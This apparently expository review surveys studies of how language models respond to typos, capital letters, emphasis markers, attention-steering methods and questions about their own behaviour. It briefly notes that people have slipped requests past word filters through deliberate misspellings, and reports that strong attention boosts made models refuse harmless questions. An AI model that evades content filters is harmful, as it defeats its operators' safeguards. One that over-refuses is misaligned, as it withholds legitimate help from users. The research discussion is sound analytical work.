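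*Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that Llama models identify scrambled words mainly from their letters, with context playing a minimal role. This may be because context is rarely needed. In the corpus count, the letters alone are enough to identify the word in about 39 cases out of 40. Ordinary typos may require more context because they can add a wrong letter or remove a right one, but the paper tested only scrambling.

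Tsuji and colleagues found some evidence that models use context to handle typos. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They looked for neurons, individual values inside the layers, that responded more strongly to typos than to correctly spelled text or text split into tokens differently. Every model had many such neurons in its middle layers, where earlier research suggests models combine information from the whole text.

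These neurons probably help with word forms in general, not just with correcting typos. When the researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos, the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B fell from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on correctly spelled ones. In the two larger Gemma models, accuracy also fell at least as much on correctly spelled text as on misspelled text.

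### What typos cost in accuracy

Many tests insert random letters, which is not how people mistype. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards used for different languages. It replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two that a typist would type with different hands. It puts more errors in longer words and leaves numbers unchanged, since a mistyped number could change the correct answer. On average, people judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 with random errors.

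The researchers tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. They put errors in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in each question but left the instructions correctly spelled. The table compares how one model, Gemma 3 4B, scored with random and keyboard errors in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | Random, 10% of words | Keyboard, 10% | Random, 70% | Keyboard, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
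| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 56.3 | 55.8 | 40.7 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 76.6 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| Questions on academic subjects | 35.7 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Mathematical word problems | 46.9 | 53.8 | 12.0 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.4 | 24.2 | 29.7 |

Keyboard errors usually did less damage than random ones, especially in mathematics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text contains similar errors. If so, tests that insert random letters overestimate the harm from ordinary typing errors.

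Across all the models, misspelling lowered accuracy most in mathematics and least in judging whether one sentence follows from another. With errors in 70% of words, the Qwen models' accuracy in mathematics fell from about 40% to 27%. On the sentence task, even the OLMo models, which learned mainly from English, lost less than 10 points. Misreading one detail can make a calculation wrong, whereas the gist is often enough to compare two sentences. The difference is smaller in the table, where scores fell by 13 points on the sentence task and 15 in mathematics as keyboard errors rose from 10% to 70%.

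Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores, up to about three examples, but typos still lowered the scores by about as much as before. Instruction training also improved scores without making models more tolerant of typos.

The effect of typos also depended on the language of the prompt. With errors in 10% of words, Gemma's average score rose slightly in English but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Scores generally fell less in German and French than in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Typos also affected translation from English less than translation into English, presumably because the typos were in English, which the models knew better.

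*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, accuracy fell as typos increased, by up to 10.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. On a test of reasoning about long stories, the largest model, Phi-4, lost the most (9.8%), while some smaller models gained slightly. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models do badly because they were trained largely on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typos.

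Typos had no clear effect on accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kodavali and Singh conclude that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of spelling. A simpler explanation is that small models do little better than guessing on GPQA, so typos can hardly lower their accuracy.

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models cope better with typos. Among the Gemma 3 models in the MulTypo study, errors in 10% of words lowered the average score of the smallest by 9.9% and the largest by 3.7%. The Qwen models showed no such trend. Tsuji and colleagues found that larger models tolerated more typos, but Kodavali and Singh found no consistent benefit. Part of the disagreement may come from which models each study compared. Models in one family usually have similar training, which makes the effect of size easier to see, while differences in training between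 families can easily outweigh it.

All of these models are small by current standards. For comparison, typos in about half of the words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 4.3 points in *Brittlebench*. A few typos in an everyday request are therefore unlikely to matter much to a strong model, though a mistyped number or name still can.

### When the answer is medical advice

People ask models for advice, where an unstable answer can do harm. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 208 patients' questions in ways meant to keep the medical facts the same. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model. The smaller Llama model also recorded whether each reply, including its own, told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource.

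The researchers ran the original messages repeatedly to get a baseline for run-to-run variation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice about managing at home changed when the message changed.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or slangy wording | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
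| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Typos made the advice less consistent, but the 1-point shift towards less care could be due to chance. Switches to self-care advice that were wrong according to clinicians' answers became 1.8 points more common, a small but statistically significant increase.

The advice shifted towards less care by an average of 4.6 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* made the result sound simpler, describing a rise of 7 to 9 percent in suggestions to manage at home. That range matches the average rate at which the advice changed in either direction. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that a particular alteration reliably pushes them one way.

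Dramatic wording had the largest effect, but that effect is the hardest to interpret. A model rewrote the dramatic messages, adding words such as "really" and "very", and a patient who is "really very tired" may have a more serious symptom than one who is "tired". Simple rules added the typos and extra spaces, so those edits are less likely to have changed the symptoms described.

In a separate test with 1,333 medical cases, typos lowered the accuracy of diagnoses by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on how the model received the case. Lower case, extra spaces and a change in the patient's gender each lowered it by about as much, so part of the loss may come from something common to all the altered versions.

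Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave altered clinical cases to 36 medical students and four models. The alterations included dramatic wording, uncertain wording and changes of gender, but not typos. The researchers conclude that these changes affected the models' advice more than the students'.

Their measure, mutual information, makes this hard to establish. It shows how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other. It can't be high when the answers hardly vary, and the models almost never advised managing at home. A model that says "no" in 99 cases out of 100 and gives identical answers to both versions scores only 0.08 bits. A student who says "yes" half the time and changes one answer in five scores 0.28, despite being less consistent.

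The students changed their advice more than the models did when they read AI-written summaries instead of the original case descriptions. They recommended that patients manage at home over 30% more often, perhaps because the summaries played down or left out symptoms.

### Two readers of the same message

A surface filter checks the characters in a message against a list of words or strings and blocks the message if it finds a match. It needs very little computing, and anyone can see which entry caused a block. A language model uses the whole message to infer what the writer means. The filter can therefore block a message that the model would interpret as harmless, or allow one that the model would interpret as harmful.

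A word filter sometimes blocks harmless messages. If "kill" is on its list, it blocks "How do I kill the weeds on my patio?" If it also searches inside words, it blocks "What skills does a nurse need?" Matching only whole words solves the second problem but not the first. A filter with "idiot" on its list also blocks a teacher who quotes the insult to criticise it: "A pupil called a classmate an idiot. How can I explain why that was hurtful?" A language model can easily understand all three requests.

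The filter can also miss text that the model understands, and people have got requests past surface filters by misspelling words deliberately. Lengthening the list helps only partly, because each new entry may also match more harmless text.

Developers can instead use a filter that classifies meaning, which can tell an insult from a complaint about an insult. The filter is usually another language model, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It estimates how likely a message is to break a rule, and the application blocks the message if the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

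A filter of this kind should also work despite a few typos. Of the tasks in the MulTypo study, keyboard errors least affected judging whether one sentence follows from another, which also involves classifying meaning. This evidence is indirect, since the study didn't test filters.

A filter that classifies messages by meaning can block many harmless ones even if its error rate is low, because most messages are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 break its rules. If the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it will stop 950 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 84% of the messages it blocks will be harmless. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces mistaken blocks but lets more harmful messages through.

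The filter also adds computation, because it has to read every message and often the model's reply. The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, so a filter a tenth as large as the main model adds about a tenth to the computation needed to read a prompt. A smaller filter would add less, but small models tend to be worse at understanding damaged text and may also misjudge more harmless messages. One compromise is to run a small filter on everything and a larger one only on borderline cases. This saves computation and gives a harmless message a second check before the application blocks it.

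## Measurements inside the model: capital letters and attention

Capital letters, like misspellings, change the tokens a model receives, but people use them for emphasis. If models have learned this convention, capitalised words should get extra attention. Researchers can check this in open models by reading the attention values. They can also change those values without changing the text, which shows the effect of extra attention alone.

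### How a model divides its attention

A model computes attention in many separate units called heads. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can have about a thousand of them, spread over its layers. For the token being processed, each head gives a score to that token and every earlier one. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k))

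Here s(j) is the score of token j, a(j) is its share of the attention, and the sum runs over all scored tokens. The head averages information from those tokens, weighted by their shares, and passes the result on.

Adding a constant to a score multiplies its exponential, so adding log 2 doubles the exponential. Suppose an instruction holds 10% of a head's attention, and we add log 2 to the score of each of its tokens. Its part of the sum doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while the rest of the prompt stays at 0.9. The new total is 1.1, so the instruction's share becomes 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The rest of the prompt drops from 90% to 82%, because the shares always add up to 100%.

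According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, a token's direct effect on the answer through one head is its share of the attention multiplied by how strongly its information favours that answer. A token with a large share can therefore still contribute almost nothing.

### Changing nothing but the case

Dillitzer and colleagues tested 13 models, nine text-only and four that also take images. The text-only models had between 1 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers found the known answer to each benchmark question in the prompt, then changed the case of the answer and of the surrounding text separately. This gave 15 versions of each prompt with the same words in the same order. They then added up the attention that the answer's tokens received in the last layer, averaged over that layer's heads, before the model wrote anything.

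The table shows the answer's share of attention in Qwen2.5-7B, the model studied most closely. SQuAD is a reading test whose answers are phrases in a passage, while MMLU-Pro and ARC are multiple-choice tests.

| Version of the prompt | MMLU-Pro | ARC | SQuAD | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7% | 6.1% | 2.9% | |
| Answer in capitals, rest normal | 5.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% | +2.06 |
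| Answer in alternating case ("aNsWeR"), rest normal | 5.9% | 10.4% | 4.7% | +2.77 |
| Everything in capitals | 3.9% | 6.8% | 5.5% | +1.16 |
| Answer in lower case, rest in capitals | 3.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% | +0.3 |

On the multiple-choice tests, most of the effect seems to come from contrast, since capitals had little effect when the whole prompt was in capitals. But on SQuAD, the answer gained almost as much when the whole prompt was in capitals as when only the answer was.

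The last row is the reverse test, which capitalises the context and puts the answer in lower case. The figures show no clear drop in attention to the answer, although Dillitzer and colleagues describe the test as suppressing it. Across the seven text models without a thinking phase, the answer's share never fell by more than about 0.1 points. Capitalising everything else therefore doesn't draw attention away from the answer, even though capitalising the answer attracts attention to it.

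Part of the gain may come from how tokenisers split unusual forms, because the measure adds up attention over all of the answer's tokens. "Running" is one token for most of these models, while "RUNNING" is often two and "RuNnInG" is five. Putting only the answer in capitals lengthened the average 202-token prompt by 1.3%, or about three tokens, and putting it in alternating case lengthened the prompt by 4.4%, or about nine tokens.

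Dillitzer and colleagues checked for this with short sentences whose token IDs, they say, stayed the same when the case changed. That can't be right, because a model given identical tokens would behave identically. Presumably only the number of tokens stayed the same. The shift was still 0.54 points for capitals and 2.35 for alternating case, so splitting doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may explain a good part of it for capitals.

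The same pattern appeared in German, Spanish and Russian, where capitalising the answer raised its share by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

### More attention, but not always better answers

In most models, alternating case helped less than capitals, though it should have helped more if attention were what mattered. The table gives the answer's share of attention on MMLU-Pro, followed by accuracy.

| Model | Normal | Answer in capitals | Answer in alternating case |
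|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.2%, 14.5% correct | 1.4%, 17.3% correct | 1.9%, 17.1% correct |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0%, 29.8% correct | 3.7%, 44.6% correct | 3.4%, 21.8% correct |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7%, 29.6% correct | 2.2%, 44.2% correct | 2.7%, 20.4% correct |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7%, 39.1% correct | 5.0%, 40.9% correct | 5.9%, 31.9% correct |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.6%, 52.7% correct | 4.6%, 61.1% correct | 5.3%, 51.1% correct |

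The size of the shift in attention doesn't predict the gain in accuracy either. With capitals, Llama's attention to the answer rose by half a point and its accuracy by almost 15 points. Qwen2.5 7B's attention shifted more, but its accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

The gains from capitals are less impressive than they look because the researchers capitalised only the correct option, so a model could find the answer by picking the option that looked different. On SQuAD, which has no rival options, capitals changed most models' scores by less than 2 points. A fairer test would capitalise a wrong option in half of the questions. If accuracy fell by as much on those as it rose on the others, the capitals would be acting as a hint about which option to pick.

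On a programming test, capitalising the target raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved from 11.9% to 17.0%. Putting the entire prompt in lower case, which emphasises nothing, also raised it to 17.0%, so a gain from capitals does not by itself show that emphasis helped.

Alternating case attracts attention but still does harm. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves too little attention for the rest of the prompt. That could be true in a few heads, since one head in layer 24 gave the target 18.9 points more attention. But the average shift is under 3 points, so the rest of the prompt keeps nearly all the attention it had before.

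The researchers' other explanation, that alternating case changes what the model gets from a word as well as how much weight the word receives, is more convincing. They compared the model's internal values for each style with those for normal text, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.50 for capitals and only 0.34 for alternating case, so heavy attention to a badly garbled word may do little good.

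Dillitzer and colleagues wrote 500 neutral sentences, changed the case of one word in each, and asked Qwen2.5-7B, without suggesting an answer, which single word had received its "primary focus". The model named the chosen word 12.6% of the time in normal text, 92.6% when the word was in capitals and 81.8% when it was in alternating case. When the word was in capitals and the rest of the sentence was in alternating case, the figure was 35.0%. These results are good evidence that the model can pick out a capitalised word and treat it as emphasised, but not that it can observe its own attention, because the capitalised word is the obvious answer to the question.

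### Does thinking remove the effect?

Two of the text models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, are reasoning models. Their attention to the answer rose by at most 0.23 and 0.07 points, respectively, and their accuracy mostly stayed within half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that thinking filters out letter case.

Their measurements can't show this because they recorded attention before the first output token, when the models hadn't generated any reasoning. The shifts were also small mainly because these models gave the answer very little attention to begin with. On ARC, capitals raised the answer's share of attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 0.6% to 0.9%, which is proportionally at least as large as the rise from 6.1% to 8.3% in Qwen2.5-7B.

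The accuracy figures are no better as evidence, because they are so close to zero that they will stay steady however the capitals change. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 6.8% on ARC, where guessing would get about 25%, and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.9%. Most likely the scoring software found no answer in most of their replies, perhaps because the replies ended before the reasoning was finished.

Among the models that also take images, the thinking versions were, if anything, more sensitive to letter case. Changing the case of an image's description moved attention from the image to the text, reducing the image's share by 13% to 15% on average in the two thinking models and by about 11% in the other two. It is still unknown whether reasoning keeps capitals from affecting a model's final answer.

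### Asterisks, quotation marks and tags

Researchers have also compared emphasis markers other than capitals with attention. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, gave nine older open models a passage and a question about it. They marked the passage, the question or both with asterisks, quotation marks or pairs of tags containing the word "mark" or "emphasize".

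Across the four models studied in most detail, emphasis raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 47.3%. Putting the passage before the question helped much more. Without emphasis, accuracy was 49.9% with the passage first and 36.4% with the question first. The largest gains from emphasis tended to come when the question came first. In that order, "emphasize" tags around the passage raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 2021 model, from 33.3% to 69.0% on one dataset. Moving the passage to the front, without tags, raised it to 64.5%.

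Shaier and colleagues also measured attention to the marked text in two versions of GPT-2, and found no consistent link between that attention and accuracy. Switching the markers around the passage from asterisks to quotation marks more than doubled attention to the passage in both versions, but accuracy rose from 31.0% to 35.8% in the larger version and fell from 44.9% to 41.2% in the smaller one. Shaier and colleagues gave no attention figures for unmarked text, so the study can't show whether adding markers increases attention.

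### Boosting attention directly

Someone who runs an open model can skip the markers and change the attention shares directly. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this, but the experiments show how much emphasis could achieve if a model responded to it fully.

The best-known early method is PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023). The user marks part of the prompt. In selected attention heads, the software multiplies the attention to everything outside that part by 0.01, then rescales all the attention weights to add up to 1 again. Selecting the heads is slow because researchers must first test this change on each head separately to see whether the model does better on sample tasks.

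The table shows how LLaMA-7B did on three tasks. In the first two, the researchers marked the instruction, which was either to answer in a data format called JSON or to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In the third, they marked the sentence stating a person's occupation.

| Method | Valid format | Pronouns replaced | Occupation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
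| Asterisks around the marked part | 18.6% | 39.1% | 90.6% |
| Quotation marks around it | 4.6% | 20.6% | 89.8% |
| PASTA | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 88.2% | 83.7% | 93.5% |

Putting asterisks or quotation marks around a fact helped a little, but putting them around an instruction made performance much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because such markers are rare in training text. LLaMA-7B's lack of instruction training probably also contributed, since the model may have treated an instruction in quotation marks as something to quote rather than obey. Today's chat models have seen a lot of text that uses asterisks for emphasis, so these losses are weak evidence of how they would respond.

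SpotLight, described in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), checks the marked text's current share of attention in every head, so no one has to choose heads. If the share is below a target, normally 10%, it adds log(target/current share) to the scores of the marked tokens. The worked example above, where the current share is 10%, shows what SpotLight would do with a target of 20%. The new share falls slightly short of the target because raising the marked tokens' scores also raises the total that the share is measured against.

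Venkateswaran and Contractor tested the attention boost on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. The share of prompts for which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction rose from 42% to 51%, compared with 44% for PASTA. For the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, it rose from 49% to 55%. When each prompt contained ten instructions, the share rose from 16% to 23% for Llama and from 21% to 28% for Qwen. The boost helped models of very different sizes, but both still missed at least one of the ten instructions in more than 70% of prompts.

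The third method, InstABoost, is the simplest. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant to the instruction's attention scores in every head, however much attention it already gets. They tested Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks and tuned the strength of the boost for each. When the instruction was to express an emotion, success rose from 69% with the written instruction alone to 88% with the boost. When it was to adopt a particular AI persona, success rose from 86% to 93%. On factual questions, where a boost can't supply missing facts, success stayed at 62.5%.

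A boost strengthens whatever text it is applied to, harmful instructions included, so it isn't a safety measure in itself.

Each of the two later studies found its own method better than the earlier ones, so the ranking calls for some caution. SpotLight did beat InstABoost on the emotion tasks, scoring 93%. The methods also differ in speed. *Spotlight Your Instructions* reports a modest slowdown. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a method that alters tokens before the scores are computed, which adds 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for PASTA.

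### When the boost is too strong

The three methods differ most in their effect on a head that initially gives the instruction almost no attention. The table shows the results of their formulas for two heads, one that initially gives the instruction 0.1% of its attention and one that gives it 10%.

| Method | From 0.1% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, in a selected head | 9.1% | 91.7% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
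| SpotLight, target 40% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| InstABoost, multiplied by 3 | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| InstABoost, multiplied by 19 | 1.9% | 67.9% |

With a high target, SpotLight makes every head put nearly a third of its attention on the instruction, including heads with other functions, such as tracking the user's question. InstABoost barely changes those heads, even at high strength.

This may explain an example in which Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and then asked, "How do you define art?" With SpotLight's target at 20%, the model gave a mournful definition of art. At 40% it wrote only about its sadness and never mentioned art. With InstABoost, the model stayed on the question even when the instruction's weight was multiplied by 19. Guardieiro and colleagues similarly explain that a fixed target can push the attention to the question too low.

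PASTA can go wrong in the same way, so the choice of heads matters. When Zhang and colleagues boosted every head in LLaMA-7B, the model did worse on the formatting task than with no boost. Boosting only selected heads in GPT-J raised its share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share of replies that also named the right occupation still fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

Putting too much weight on an instruction to refuse dangerous requests can make models refuse harmless ones too. As Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's target, models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. With PASTA, two models refused every harmless question in one test. At extreme SpotLight settings, the models' output stopped making sense.

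### Are capitals a weak boost?

Capitals look like a mild version of these methods if we compare only the size of the shift. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitalising the answer raised its average share of attention from about 4.2% to 6.3%. Multiplying its weight by about 1.5 would have the same effect, but Guardieiro and colleagues tried multipliers of up to 20. This comparison is rough because it treats an average over many heads as a single head.

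Unlike a direct boost to attention, which changes only how much weight a token gets, capitals also replace the token itself. Any change in the answer could therefore come from the extra attention, the new tokens or what the model has learned about why people use capitals. The results for alternating case show that the tokens can matter more than the attention.

Emphasis in words seems to work differently again. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* added the sentence "You must always follow this constraint." to an instruction that a later message contradicted. The pattern of attention heads that favoured the later message stayed almost the same. On the simpler prompts, compliance rose from 7% to 11% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 32% in the 70B version. Changing the model's internal values to strengthen the first instruction and weaken the later one raised compliance to between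 70% and 92% across the models and prompts. Part of that advantage comes from weakening the later instruction, which an emphatic sentence doesn't do. The larger model's gain shows that emphasis can change behaviour without an obvious change in measurements of attention heads.

Changing the prompt can sometimes help as much as boosting the model's attention to part of it. In five-turn conversations, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that accuracy fell by about 20% when the instructions appeared only at the start, and by about 5% when the user repeated them in every turn. With SpotLight, which boosts attention to the instructions, accuracy fell by 9% on average without repetition.

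To find out whether capitals work through attention, researchers could capitalise an instruction, measure the extra attention it receives, and then directly boost attention to the lower-case version by the same amount. If the model followed both versions equally often, the extra attention would be enough to explain the effect. If it followed the capitalised version more often, something else about capitals would have to matter. None of these studies ran that test. Dillitzer and colleagues capitalised answers rather than instructions, and the boosting studies didn't use capitals.

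## Tests of what models can say about language

When an instruction doesn't work, people often ask the model why, or which of two phrasings it would follow more reliably. Models answer such questions fluently, but a model can correctly explain that people use capitals for emphasis and still be unable to predict how capitals affect its own output.

Researchers can check a model's answer to a question about a sentence by comparing it with the probabilities the model gives that sentence. If the question is about a prompt, they can change the prompt and see how the model responds.

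### Asking about a sentence and reading its probability

A model that has learned English grammar should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of each sentence by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it. Researchers can also ask the model which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models.

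They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing between two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
- judging one sentence at a time
- choosing the better of two sentences

Reading a model's probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking the model directly. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from ordinary next-word prediction. Models did better when they were given both sentences together than when they judged each alone.

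A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the rule. To answer, the model must also understand the question, compare the sentences and turn its preference into a "1" or a "2". Hu and Levy tested only small or early models, the newest from the GPT-3.5 generation, and gave them no worked examples.

Larger models have mostly overcome this difficulty. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately when measured by their probabilities than when asked directly, while larger models did better when asked. However, a model's correct answer about English may reveal nothing about the model itself.

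### Does a model know itself better than a near twin does?

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for what people know about their own minds without outside evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it.

Song and colleagues tested whether models have this kind of access to their own probabilities. For each pair of sentences, S1 and S2, they calculated how strongly the model's probabilities favoured S1:

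ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

ΔDirect is the difference between the log probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, S1 and S2. If the model makes S1 four times as probable as S2, ΔDirect is log 4, or about 1.4, and if it makes them equally probable, ΔDirect is 0. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better and calculated ΔMeta, the difference between the log probabilities of its two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

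If a model can access its own probabilities, ΔMeta should rise and fall with ΔDirect. But the two could also move together because the model has learned English, and every good model gives badly formed sentences low probability. Song and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with every other model's probabilities. The most useful comparisons were between versions of the same OLMo-2 model that differed only in the random values from which training began. A model with privileged access to its own probabilities should predict them better than it predicts the other version's.

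The study tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 sentence pairs. The main analysis used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers correlated about as well with the probabilities of a twin or another model from the same family, with no significant difference. Only the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was lower, by about 0.03.

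A second experiment used simple word choices, including some in meaningless sentences and random strings of words. These choices had no correct answer that would lead the models to agree, so any self-knowledge should have been easier to see, but the result was the same.

The answers and the probabilities also often favoured different sentences. Agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For comparison, two methods that are each right 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on only about 81% with a score of 0.25.

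This is a null result, so it can't rule out self-knowledge in other models or on other subjects. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, but the probabilities required for the test aren't available for most of those models.

Other apparent cases of self-knowledge have simpler explanations. One study reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a follow-up in which models wrote factual or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns and invented creatures. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model asked for a factual sentence generally reported a low temperature, and a different model shown the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as well.

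Some evidence is more favourable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers insert a pattern into a model's internal values and ask whether it detects the change. The pattern isn't in the prompt, so the model can't find it by rereading the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results on privileged access "mixed". A model that can detect an inserted pattern may still be unable to tell which words in a prompt changed its answer.

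### What models understand about written emphasis

Emphasis can change what a sentence implies. *Can LLMs Understand the Implication of Emphasized Sentences in Dialogue?* (Lin and Lee, 2024) tested whether models could explain such implications. Lin and Lee collected 984 samples from everyday dialogues, marked the emphasised word with quotation marks, and told the models what the marks meant. People rated the explanations from 0 to 5. Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest, at 3.73, and Llama 2 7B lowest, at 2.61.

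In one dialogue, a shopper looking for a cart says there isn't a "single" one right now, emphasizing that not even one is available. Claude 3 Sonnet misinterpreted "single" as describing a cart for individual use.

More recent models do well on a harder test, which uses sentences whose truth or suitability depends on emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. For *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways (including capitals, bold and italics) and tested 17 open models with up to 35 billion parameters.

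Every model's probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose, as in Hu and Levy's study, but some larger ones did much better. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time. Larger models did slightly better than chance without the context, so a few pairs could be answered without it, but far too few to explain these scores.

Pasternak suggests that asking a model to choose between two versions of a sentence can work better than comparing their probabilities because models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, so both versions are improbable and their probabilities are noisy. To test this, he replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but less when the models were asked to choose. The number of cases in which asking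 was significantly more accurate rose from five to twelve.

He compares the two methods to comprehension and production, and argues that a complete picture needs both. The mismatch Song and colleagues found between models' answers and their probabilities therefore doesn't by itself mean the answers are wrong about language, though it still makes them a poor guide to what the model will write.

The models Pasternak tested could interpret the capitals in a sentence about Mary, but he didn't test whether they could report how capitals in an instruction affect their own behaviour.

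### Stress in speech: what a probe finds and what a model reports

Researchers can also look for information inside a model that doesn't appear in its answers. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's internal values. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used probes to study which words speakers stress when they read aloud.

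The data came from English audiobooks. Software had assigned each word one of three stress levels based on its pitch, loudness and duration. The models received only the text and had to predict these levels. The table shows results for Qwen3.8 27B on about 90,000 words, first with all three levels and then with the two stressed levels merged.

| Method | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: each word's most common label | 62.0% | 80.7% |
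| Prompt without examples | 58.6% | 78.8% |
| Prompt with 500 examples | 62.0% | 78.3% |
| Probe on the embeddings | 62.9% | 81.2% |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% | 82.3% |

The baseline ignores context, so it always gives a word such as "the" the same label. Even with 500 examples, the prompted model did no better than the baseline, while the probe on the best layer did 4.7 points better.

Most of the probe's 66.7% score comes from the identity of the word. The same kind of probe scored 62.9% on the embeddings, which represent each token before the model has used any context. The 3.8-point difference is the evidence that later layers contain information about how context affects stress.

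This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe learns from labelled data to extract a pattern that could be there without affecting anything the model writes. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change those internal values and see whether the output changes, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis caution that the result doesn't imply the model has a concept of stress.

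The probe learned from about two million labelled words, while the prompt contained at most 500 labelled sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because training the probe improves the measuring instrument and leaves the model unchanged. They also checked whether the model had only misplaced the boundaries between the levels, but adjusting its answers with up to 500 labelled sentences raised its accuracy only to 62.3%. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't help, and neither did asking about words two at a time.

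The prompted model's overall accuracy equals the baseline's, but a more sensitive test shows that its answers contain some of the information about context that the probe finds. The test used words that are stressed in some places and not in others, and measured how well each method distinguished stressed from unstressed uses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.69. The prompted model scored 0.63 with 500 examples, but only 0.53 without any.

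Some of the prompted model's errors are hardly errors, because the correct label records how one reader happened to read the word. In a sample of passages with two readers, the readers gave a word the same level 64% of the time. The model agreed with one reader 61% of the time and with the other 62%, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The best model with access to the recordings reached 84.7% on the full test.

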